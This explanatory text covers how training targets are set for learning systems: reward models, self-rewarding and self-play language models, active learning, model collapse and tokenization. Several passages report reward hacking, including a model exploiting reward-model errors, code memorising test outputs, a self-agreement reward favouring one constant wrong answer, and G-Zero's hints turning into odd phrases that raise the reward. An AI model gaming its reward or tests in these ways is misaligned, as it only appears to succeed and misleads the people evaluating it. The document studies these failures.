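Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that supervised learning requires a target against which to correct each guess, but not a person to supply it. People could not label the trillions of tokens in a language model's training data by hand, but next-token prediction takes its labels from the text. Image generators learn in a similar way. Developers add random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict the noise, which the developers already know.

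People still set the target when a system learns without a teacher, though it may not look that way. The Russian control theorist Yakov Tsypkin (1968) addressed a similar impression in an article on "self-learning". He gave criteria for judging how well a system teaches itself, then found algorithms that optimize them. The Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Technology article concludes from this that unsupervised learning is "somewhat of an illusion", because a designer sets the standard of performance at the outset, whether or not anyone supplies answers later. For a language model, people chose the texts and decided to score predictions of the next token.

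That target differs from what users want. If many web pages answer a medical question with the same myth, a model that predicts web text well should give the myth a high probability, even if its training data also contain the correct answer. Lower loss means better text prediction, which is often useful but does not always lead to better answers.

Developers therefore add other targets after pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, its loss is

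−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability that a person would prefer a. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If a scores 2 points higher, it falls to 0.13. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores.

The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so there was no single human preference for the reward model to learn. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the contractors' judgments and the instructions the researchers wrote for them. It also reflects the reward model's mistakes, because the language model is trained on the reward model's scores rather than directly on a person's.

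Answers in mathematics and programming are easier to check, because a program can compare a final answer with a known one or run code against a set of tests. A person decides what the program checks, but doesn't need to be present when it runs. DeepSeek used rewards based on such checks to train reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), together with a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The company avoided a learned reward model for this training because the language model might exploit the reward model's errors, a problem known as reward hacking. A fixed checker can also have gaps. If the tests for a sorting function use only three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists and returns them will pass.

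### Models that grade their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave more of this work to the model in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They began with Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on human-written examples of good answers and on examples of how to grade them. The training then ran in rounds:

1. The model writes four answers to each prompt in a newly generated set.
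2. The same model grades every answer from 0 to 5.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the better one.
4. The updated model writes and grades the answers for the next round.

The model took over judging each answer. The researchers still wrote the grading instruction, which awards points for relevance, coverage of the question, usefulness, clarity and expert quality. They also chose the starting examples, the rule for forming pairs, the DPO loss and the number of rounds.

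An outside judge, GPT-4, compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of comparisons before any self-graded training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its grading also improved, with agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%. But its answers more than doubled in length, and automated judges tend to favour long answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain in wins came from better content.

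In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues also had the model compare its own judgments, and trained it to prefer the better ones. After this training, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of the test that corrects for answer length. The model now supplied labels for both answering and grading. People still wrote the instructions for each kind of judgment and added a rule that favoured shorter answers when the scores were close.

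A model can also write the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025), language models wrote a separate list of criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. The researchers gave instructions for writing a rubric rather than for grading an answer.

In all these methods, the model may reward its own errors. Shafayat and colleagues tested a simple case in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Their model answered each mathematics problem several times and received a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. At first it improved about as much as a model trained with the correct answers, because the most common answer was often right. But the reward depends only on agreement, so it can also favour a wrong answer that the model gives every time, and a model could receive the full reward by answering 7 to every problem.

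Outside evidence makes this less likely. For *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI had its model compare its own answers against rubrics, some written by people, and kept training the model's judgment on tasks with checkable answers. This helps to the extent that good judgment in mathematics and code carries over to tasks such as writing, where no program can check the model's judgment.

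### When to act on a prediction

The Encyclopedia article includes the performance element in its model of learning because what a system should learn depends on how someone will use the result. The same learned function can also produce different behaviour depending on how someone uses it, as when the spam filter's threshold is changed.

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a patient has pneumonia. If a missed case costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, then sending the patient home has an expected cost of 10p, and calling the patient back has an expected cost of 1 − p. Calling the patient back is cheaper when

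10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11.

The right threshold is therefore about 9%. A patient with p = 0.2 probably doesn't have pneumonia, but sending that patient home has an expected cost of 2, compared with 0.8 for a callback. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. It equals 1/2 only when the costs are equal, and the Encyclopedia article notes that the best rule is then to pick the most probable class. A learner cannot work out the threshold from the labels, because they record who had pneumonia but not these costs.

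The calculation also requires p to be a real probability, so that about one in five patients with p = 0.2 have the disease. The X-ray networks' predictions often did not match actual disease rates at hospitals where the networks had not been trained. Zech and colleagues measured the match with a slope that should equal 1. It was 0.047 when a network trained at Mount Sinai made predictions for NIH, and 10.4 when one trained at NIH made predictions for Mount Sinai. A threshold of 1/11 would therefore have corresponded to a different actual risk of disease at each hospital.

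Zech and colleagues chose their thresholds differently, to catch at least 95% of the positive images in each test set, as a screening program might. When the network trained on both hospitals was tested on images from those hospitals, 28% of the images it flagged were positive. In Indiana, where pneumonia labels were rare, only 1.3% of the flagged images were positive, and the network flagged 77% of the images without pneumonia. Someone has to decide whether a screening program with that many false alarms is worth running.

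In the health-care program, the performance element included doctors. The program automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%, so the doctors corrected little of the label's bias when they could have corrected much of it. Moving the cut-off would not have solved the problem either, because the scores underestimated Black patients' needs at every cut-off above the median.

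### The code around a language model

The temperature, T, is one setting in the code that picks a language model's tokens. The code raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 1, the code samples from them unchanged. At T = 0.5, they become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and as T approaches 0, the code almost always picks the most probable token. A low temperature suits a task with one right answer, while a higher one gives more varied drafts of a story.

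The code can also sample several answers from the model and keep one. If a model solves a programming problem 30% of the time, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Attempts by one model often share the same mistake, so the gain is usually smaller. The program also needs a way to recognize a correct answer, such as a set of tests.

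Tools also change how a system behaves. When a model produces the text of a search query, the surrounding program can print it, or run the search and add the results to the model's input. The same program decides how many steps the model may take, which files it can reach and whether a person must approve an action first. Developers and their customers usually write this code, although some agents now edit their own. A wrong command in a chat window wastes a little of the reader's time, but a program that runs the command automatically could delete a database. Running the command therefore calls for a much higher probability threshold than displaying it, even though the model gives the command the same probability in both cases.

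## Can a learner choose its own training data?

In the standard case, people collect the examples, discard the bad ones and label the rest before training starts. Researchers call this passive learning. Its main advantage is a mathematical guarantee about performance on new examples, which can fail once the learner influences its own data.

### The guarantee behind passive learning

In *Learning to Teach*, the standard problem has two fixed but unknown distributions. Inputs come from P(x), and a supervisor labels them according to P(y|x). For the spam filter, P(x) describes the mail that arrives, and P(y|x) gives the chance that a particular message is spam.

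Suppose the owner of a finished filter tests it on n new messages drawn independently from these distributions. The probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

With 1,000 messages and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.013, so the measured rate is almost certainly within five percentage points of the true rate. A looser bound applies to the rate measured on the training examples if the hypothesis space is not too large.

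Both bounds assume that the examples come from the distribution the filter will face in use. Neither applied when the pneumonia detector moved from its two training hospitals to Indiana, where it did worse. So people can break this assumption too, by collecting data from places unlike those where the system will be used.

### Buying only the useful labels

In active learning, the program chooses which examples to have labeled. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 batches of a medicine, ordered by age, and wants to know which have spoiled. Every batch up to some unknown age is good, every older one is spoiled, and the test never makes a mistake. The program then works as follows:

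1. Test the batch in the middle of the range still in doubt.
2. If it is good, so are all the younger ones. If it is spoiled, so are all the older ones. Either way, about half the range is settled.
3. Repeat until the oldest known good batch is next to the youngest known spoiled one.

The cut-off can lie in 1,001 places, counting both ends. Ten tests can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so ten are enough. Testing every batch would take 1,000 tests, and ten tests on random batches would usually leave more than 100 possible places for the cut-off.

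The program chooses only which batches to test. People supply the pool of batches, the test and the rule of halving the range. They also assume a single cut-off, which accounts for most of the saving in tests. If exactly one batch were spoiled and it could be anywhere, each good result would rule out only that batch, and the search could take 999 tests.

Errors in the labels are also more harmful here. If each test has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time, and one error can send the search permanently into the wrong half. Testing each batch three times and taking the majority result raises that chance to about 75%, but takes 30 tests. This assumes the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if the testing machine had a fault.

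The examples the learner chooses are not a random sample. If the oldest 100 batches are spoiled, the ten tests find four spoiled batches and six good ones. Estimating the spoilage rate from those results would give 40% instead of 10%. The evaluator therefore needs a separate random sample, even though the learner doesn't.

Control engineers made a similar distinction by the 1970s. According to the Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Technology article, an "active adaptive" controller accounts for the further observations it will receive and regulates its learning accordingly, while a passive one uses only the measurements it has. Engineers studied passive controllers much more because the algorithms were simpler.

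### A teacher model picks the examples

A second learning system can also learn the rule for choosing examples. In *Learning to Teach*, Fan, Tian and colleagues proposed a teacher model that could choose a student model's training data, loss function and hypothesis space, but they tested only the choice of data.

The student was an ordinary neural network that received labeled examples in random batches. The teacher, a small network, decided which examples in each batch to keep. Its inputs included the student's loss on each example, the student's predicted probabilities and how long training had been running. At the end of a run, the teacher received the reward

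−log(t/T′),

where t is the number of batches before the student reached a set accuracy on held-out examples, and T′ is the maximum allowed. Reaching it in half the allowed batches earned 0.69, while reaching it in a tenth earned 2.30. Reinforcement learning then made the more successful choices likelier.

On handwritten digits, the student reached 96% accuracy with about 45% of the examples it needed without a teacher. On sentiment classification of movie reviews, the teacher raised final accuracy from 88.54% to 89.46%, while a hand-written rule that moved from easy examples to hard ones reached 88.80%. The teacher's learned rule also moved from easy to hard on the reviews, but on images it increasingly discarded the easy examples. A teacher trained with a simple network on digits could also speed up training of a much deeper network on photographs.

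The teacher depended on human labels for both the pool and the held-out examples that determined the reward. People also chose the accuracy threshold and the features the teacher saw.

Later work addressed the other choices separately. *Learning to Teach with Dynamic Loss Functions* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) used a teacher to adjust the student's loss function during training. Work on architecture search addressed the choice of hypothesis space. For language models, a program can choose how much data to draw from each source instead of selecting individual examples. *DoReMi* (Xie et al., 2023) used a model with 280 million parameters to set these proportions for one with 8 billion. The larger model needed 2.6 times fewer training steps to match the accuracy of one trained on the default mixture.

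### Writing the examples: SEAL

A teacher that selects from a pool cannot help if the pool has no suitable example. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that trains models to write their own examples. The model produces a "self-edit" of training text, update settings or both.

In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters had to absorb a short passage so that it could later answer questions without seeing it. The passages and questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The training worked as follows:

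1. The model reads a passage and writes five candidate self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. For each candidate, a program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the text, changing only a small set of added weights.
3. Each copy answers questions without the passage, and GPT-4.1 checks its answers against reference answers.
4. The program keeps the candidate that led to the best score, and fine-tunes the original model to write more like it.

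The researchers ran two rounds with 50 passages each, then tested the model on 974 questions about 200 other passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage at a time and on all 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's statements before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
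| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's statements after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect, so the form of the training text matters. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 is small for single passages but larger for 200. Part of the improvement may come from length, since Zweiger and colleagues found that just asking for longer self-edits also helped.

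In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters chose its own update settings for visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. These were the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, whether to add rotated or otherwise altered copies of the examples, and whether the loss covered all tokens or only those of the output. After SEAL training, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. But the test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, and the researchers had picked puzzles solvable with good settings. A configuration designed by people solved all eight.

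SEAL's outside signal comes from the SQuAD reference answers for the passages and the correct outputs for the puzzles. Without them, the program could not identify the best self-edit. Checking is also slow, because each self-edit needs its own training run and test, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it still has the passage, which would make unlabeled text usable but remove the independent check.

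When the researchers applied self-edits one after another, the model gradually forgot earlier passages. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, addressed this by training a model to choose which of its layers to update. The reward is

accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier ones,

where people set λ, the weight given to forgetting. In their tests, the model learned new passages better and retained more than with ordinary sequential fine-tuning. A second version needs no questions, because it replaces accuracy with the probability that the model gives to the text. That makes unlabeled documents usable, although, as in pretraining, better text prediction does not always mean better answers.

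People also wrote the instruction that asks SEAL's model for implications of the passage. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a model write this instruction and choose some of the training settings. This approach reached at most 45.1% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written instruction, which asks the model to rewrite the passage in several ways. The model's proposals soon became very similar. Showing it a record of its best and worst earlier instructions helped for a while, but could also make the proposals become similar faster.

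### Setting the problems: Absolute Zero

SEAL still needs people to provide the passages. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both invented coding problems and solved them, with Python supplying the correct answers.

Each problem is built from a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, and the input is [3, 1, 3]. Python runs it and returns [1, 3]. From this, the system can set three kinds of problem:

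- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Here [3, 1] would be as good as [3, 1, 3].
- Given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

For the first two kinds, the model receives some of its earlier problems and writes a new program and input. Python checks that the program runs, avoids a list of forbidden packages and returns the same output when run twice. The model then tries to solve the problem and earns a reward of 1 if Python confirms its answer.

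The model also earns a reward for setting the problem. This reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, except that it is 0 when every attempt fails. The model earns 0.75 for a problem solved in two of eight attempts, 0.25 for one solved in six, and 0 for one solved in all eight. Both kinds of reward update the same weights, so the problems can become harder as the model improves.

The researchers supplied only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for coding, had already learned from a large body of text and code. People also designed the three kinds of problem, the rewards and the checks.

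The model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its coding score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 and its mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had trained only on its own coding problems. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated problems. The gain depended heavily on the starting model. Among Qwen coding models, it increased with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used curated problems.

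*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested what the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models had gained from training. Each model had up to k attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models did slightly better with many, though this second difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach. For example, raising a model's success rate on a problem from 10% to 60% makes a large difference on one attempt but almost none over 50, because the original model would already succeed at least once 99% of the time.

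Chae and colleagues also found that the models' outputs became less varied during training. When they changed the reward to favour problems that the model solved half the time, final accuracy fell by 2%, so someone still has to choose and test the rule for setting problems.

### Problems without a correct answer

Running Python code can't determine whether an essay or a piece of advice is good, so systems that set themselves open-ended tasks need another training signal. Several of these systems have stopped improving after a few rounds. *G-Zero* (2026) trains one model to write tasks with hints and rewards it when a hint strongly changes the probabilities that a second model assigns to its own answers. In an exploratory third round, the second model's answers became so short that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate training pairs. The paper attributes this partly to reward hacking,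 because the hints had become odd phrases that changed the probabilities without giving useful guidance.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge as well. The labels come from how each answer was produced, because a judge that learned from its own scores, as in self-rewarding training, could reinforce its own biases. One model sets tasks and another answers them, and the judge learns to prefer the second model's answers to the first's. It also learns to prefer an answer built up from sub-questions to one written in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues report improvement through at least ten rounds, while *G-Zero* and an earlier method, *R-Zero*, declined after two.

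This system also has an outside signal, because its judge began as a ready-made reward model with 8 billion parameters. The labels also assume that an answer assembled from parts is better. Such an answer is often more complete, but it can also repeat or contradict itself, and the judge would still learn to prefer it. A longer run may not bring further gains either. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) studied another self-play method and found that most of the improvement came early and that scores levelled off after the third of six rounds.

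### When models train on their own output

A model that trains on its own output can lose information even if it starts out perfectly accurate. Suppose a word appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. If it generates 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the word. A second model trained only on those documents could not learn the word, and neither could later models each trained only on the previous one's output.

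This kind of loss is called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. With no original text after the first generation, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, the decline was small.

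Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested a fuller version of this remedy in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They kept all the real data and added each generation's synthetic data to it. For linear regression, they could calculate the result exactly. If each generation replaces the previous data, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first model. If the data accumulate, the multiple is

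1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is therefore 10 times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second. Experiments with language models, images and molecules showed the same pattern, with errors growing when data were replaced and staying bounded when they accumulated.

Even when the error is bounded, it is larger than that of the first model, which was trained only on real data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) found, also for regression, that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two findings are compatible because an error can stay bounded without continuing to fall as data increase. In practice, keeping real data prevents errors from growing without limit but does not make synthetic data as good as real data.

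These experiments also trained on synthetic data without checking its quality. SEAL discards self-edits that lead to worse answers, and Absolute Zero rewards only answers that Python confirms, so errors are less likely to pass from one round to the next. But checking does not protect variety, because a filter that keeps only correct solutions will accept the same one repeatedly. Cheong and colleagues and Chae and colleagues both saw variety fall despite an outside check.

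### Data that change because a model is in use

A model can also change its future training data without being able to choose them. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied cases in which people respond to a model's predictions. The data then come from a distribution D(θ), which depends on the parameters θ of the model in use, so P(x) and P(y|x) are no longer fixed as they are in passive learning.

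Suppose an app forecasts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long. If the app forecasts θ minutes, the trip takes 40 − 0.5θ minutes on average. A forecast of 40 minutes keeps so many drivers away that the trip takes 20. After the developers retrain the model on the new data, it forecasts 20. Drivers then return and raise the time to 30. Further retraining gives 25, then 27.5, and the forecasts settle near 26.7, where the forecast matches the travel time it causes. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

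Retraining does not always converge. If drivers react more strongly and the trip takes 40 − 1.2θ minutes, each swing is 20% larger than the last. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges when the loss function is suitably smooth and curved and the data change little enough in response to changes in the model. The resulting stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might make more accurate predictions on the data that it would produce.

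Language models similarly affect the data used to train later models, because their output ends up on web pages that developers collect. This makes it harder to keep real data alongside synthetic data, since someone first has to work out which pages people wrote.

A lender's data can have gaps because a bank learns whether a customer repays only if it approves the loan. If its model wrongly rejects reliable applicants from one district, the records never show the mistake, and retraining on them cannot correct it. A held-out sample of the same records has the same gap, so the evaluator cannot detect the mistake either. The bank could find such errors by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, but someone would have to decide how much money to risk to obtain those labels.

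## Is the data representation still made by hand?

Even a learner that picks its own examples usually can't change how they are represented. For decades people designed the representation by hand, and a good one could make an otherwise impossible problem easy.

### One extra column

The spam filter described earlier could not learn to junk strangers' mail that contains "free" or "invoice" but not both. This rule is an exclusive-or, which has four cases.

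| "free" (x₁) | "invoice" (x₂) | Product (x₁x₂) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On a graph of x₁ against x₂, the four cases are the corners of a square, and the two that should score 1 are diagonally opposite. No straight line separates them from the other two, so no choice of weights and threshold will make the filter match the rule.

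With the product x₁x₂ as a third input, the problem becomes linear, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the correct answer in every row. LMS can find those three weights.

The product x₁x₂ adds no information, since the filter already had x₁ and x₂. But a person who supplies it has done part of the learning by working out which combination matters. The number of possible products grows from one for two words to almost 50 million for 10,000 words. Samuel's checkers program could swap in a feature like this only if someone had already listed it.

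### The 2012 ImageNet result

Designing inputs by hand is called feature engineering, and image recognition depended on it until the early 2010s. Researchers wrote procedures that summarized properties of a picture, such as the directions of the edges in each small region. A fairly simple classifier then learned from the summaries.

The 2012 ImageNet competition gave entrants about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. An entry could make five guesses for each test photograph, and it made an error if none was right. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that worked from pixel values. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The two systems differed in other ways, so the features may not explain the whole gap, but the result persuaded much of the field to stop designing features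 by hand.

The three researchers did little to the pixels beyond resizing each picture and subtracting the average value at each position. They instead used their knowledge of images to add mirror images to the training data, because a flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat, and to choose an architecture that detects the same small patterns anywhere in the picture.

### Features that a network computes for itself

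A small network can build the missing product for the spam filter. It first computes two intermediate values from the original inputs:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network's output is h₁ − 2h₂. If one word is present, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. If both are present, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0. For inputs of 0 and 1, h₂ always equals x₁x₂, so the network computes the same formula as before. Nobody has to supply the product, because gradient descent can find suitable weights by reducing the error on the four cases, though it gets stuck from some starting weights.

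Deeper networks repeat this step, with each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In AlexNet, many units in the first layer came to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combined these into more complex patterns.

These intermediate features are a learned internal representation, and they change whenever the weights do. The input format stays fixed during training. AlexNet, for example, received three colour values per pixel throughout. Deep learning automated much of feature design, but people still choose the input format.

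### How text becomes numbers

A language model's input is a list of token numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, produces them, usually by byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes BPE as repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols in a body of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. For example, if the text is "banana bandana" and merges may not cross the space, BPE first merges "a" and "n" into "an", which occurs four times.

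1. The words start as b-a-n-a-n-a and b-a-n-d-a-n-a. The most frequent pair is a-n, which occurs four times, so "an" becomes a token. The words are now b-an-an-a and b-an-d-an-a.
2. The pairs b-an and an-a both occur twice. BPE takes the one that comes first and makes "ban" a token, which gives ban-an-a and ban-d-an-a.
3. The pair an-a still occurs twice, so "ana" becomes a token. The words are now ban-ana and ban-d-ana.

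Three merges have turned 13 letters into five tokens. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to a new word, so "cabana" becomes c-a-ban-a. It ends in the same three letters as "banana" but not in the same token, because the second merge has already put the n into "ban".

The model receives only the tokens' numbers. If "ban" is number 257 and "ana" is 258, then "banana" arrives as 257, 258, and neither number shows which letters its token contains. The model has to learn the letters from other text, such as passages that spell words out.

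So a program already makes part of the representation, but it chooses merges by how often pairs occur, not by whether they help the language model. People choose the text in which it counts pairs, the size of the vocabulary and the rule about spaces. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) point out in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* that the model cannot revise its tokenizer once training starts.

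### What tokens do to spelling and sums

Reading text as tokens rather than bytes saves a great deal of computation. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and an English letter takes up one. Limisiewicz and colleagues report that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, which has 128,000 tokens, fits about 4.57 bytes of English into each token, so a model that reads tokens has less than a quarter as many positions to process as one that reads bytes.

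Reading text as tokens makes spelling harder for a model. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the same data, one with Llama 3's tokenizer and one that reads bytes. On CUTE, a test of handling letters and words, the token model scored 27.5% and the byte model 54.1%. On its spelling task, the scores were 1.1% and 99.9%. More data didn't solve the problem, since Llama 3.1, trained on 16 times as much, scored 20.0% on the whole test.

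Part of that gap may be unrelated to spelling. The token model scored zero on questions about whether a word contains a given letter. Random yes-or-no guesses would score higher, so the model was probably not answering in the expected form. The token model beat the byte model at deleting a word from a sentence, by 75.5% to 56.1%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found that byte models outscored token models on the same test, by a margin that narrowed as the models grew. Their token model scored 69.9% at 200 million parameters and 80.8% at 3 billion, still below the smallest byte model's 99.2%.

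The way a tokenizer splits numbers can also affect arithmetic. If it groups digits in threes from the left, 9999 becomes 999-9 and 10000 becomes 100-00, so adding 1 changes both tokens and lengthens the last one from one digit to two. Singh and Strouse (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did arithmetic much better when commas made the groups start from the right.

### Learning where to cut

The simplest way to remove the tokenizer is to give an ordinary transformer the bytes. This takes more computation because a text has more bytes than tokens. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), Hwang, Wang and Gu compared models that used the same text and the same amount of computation. The token model had 760 million parameters and averaged 53.3% on seven benchmarks. To stay within the same computation, the plain byte model had only 210 million parameters, and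 it averaged 44.1%.

Wang and colleagues also found that token models outperform byte models when both use the same amount of compute. Their byte models did better at equal parameter counts, but they also did more computation on each sentence. Running the token model's layers four times closed most of that gap, so the byte models' advantage probably comes more from the extra computation than from the bytes themselves.

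Other designs group the bytes inside the model. Small networks handle individual bytes, while a large one, which does most of the computation, runs once per group. Pagnoni and colleagues' Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) sets the group boundaries by how hard the next byte is to predict. A small language model, trained beforehand, gives each possible next byte a probability p, and the program computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. After "Mozar", the letter t might have a probability of 99% and one other byte 1%, for an entropy of 0.08 bits. At the start of a word, eight equally likely letters would give 3 bits. BLT starts a new group where the entropy exceeds a threshold, so the large network runs more often where the next byte is hard to predict.

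With equal training compute, BLT averaged 61.1% on seven benchmarks and the token model 60.0%. But the researchers had lowered BLT's threshold after training, which raised both its scores and the number of steps it needed, so the two models did not use equal compute when run. The cuts come from the small model and a threshold that people chose, so the large network's errors have no effect on them. The researchers also had to reset the small model at each new line, because repetitive text became so predictable that the groups grew too long.

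Hwang and colleagues' H-Net learns the cuts together with everything else. It turns each byte into a vector and gives the byte a boundary score,

p = ½(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between learned projections of that byte's vector and the previous one. The score is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions, and a new chunk starts when p is at least 0.5.

A yes-or-no cut is a problem for gradient descent, which needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the loss. H-Net therefore blends the large network's output for each chunk, zₜ, with the blend for the chunk before it:

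blendₜ = pₜzₜ + (1 − pₜ) · blendₜ₋₁.

A chunk with a score p of 1 keeps its own output, while one with a score of 0.5 takes half of its output from earlier chunks. This makes the loss change smoothly with p, so training can strengthen useful boundaries and weaken others.

People still set a target for the average chunk length, because otherwise the network might keep almost every byte or compress too much. The table compares H-Net with two hand-made ways of cutting up the data, at equal compute. The token model has 1.3 billion parameters in the English comparison.

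| How the model cuts text | English, average of seven benchmarks | Chinese, one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tokenizer | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| Rule that cuts at spaces and similar characters | 57.1% | 62.9% |
| Learned, one level | 56.2% | not reported |
| Learned, two levels | 58.2% | 66.3% |

In English, one level of learned cuts did slightly worse than the rule about spaces, and most of its cuts fell at spaces. Adding a second level, which groups chunks into larger chunks, made the learned cuts better than the rule. The advantage was larger in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Learning the cuts therefore seems most useful where people have no good rule. Instella-MoE and Olmo 3 both use ready-made tokenizers.

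### Comparing losses across tokenizers

Many of these studies also report bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that this measure favours some tokenizers even before training. An untrained model that gives all 256 byte values equal probability scores 8 bits per byte. One that gives 128,000 tokens equal probability needs about 17 bits per token, or only 3.7 bits per byte at 4.57 bytes per token. Schaeffer and Koyejo also found at most a weak link between bits per byte and benchmark scores in trained models that differed only in their tokenizer and its side effects.

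The length of the test passages can also change which model scores better. Maliyawala and Lisal compared a BPE model with one that cuts text every four bytes, at about 350 million parameters. On computer code, the BPE model scored 0.600 bits per byte and the byte model 0.656, where lower is better. The BPE model's score rose to 0.843 on passages longer than those it had trained on, enough to reverse the result. The byte model did better on tasks that involved manipulating characters (53.7% to 40.0%), and the BPE model did better on tasks that involved recalling facts (16.5% to 7.0%). The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

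### Chunks that nobody asked for

A plain byte model may form something like tokens internally. Wang and colleagues had one copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, its attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words and returned to the same position while the model copied several letters in a row.

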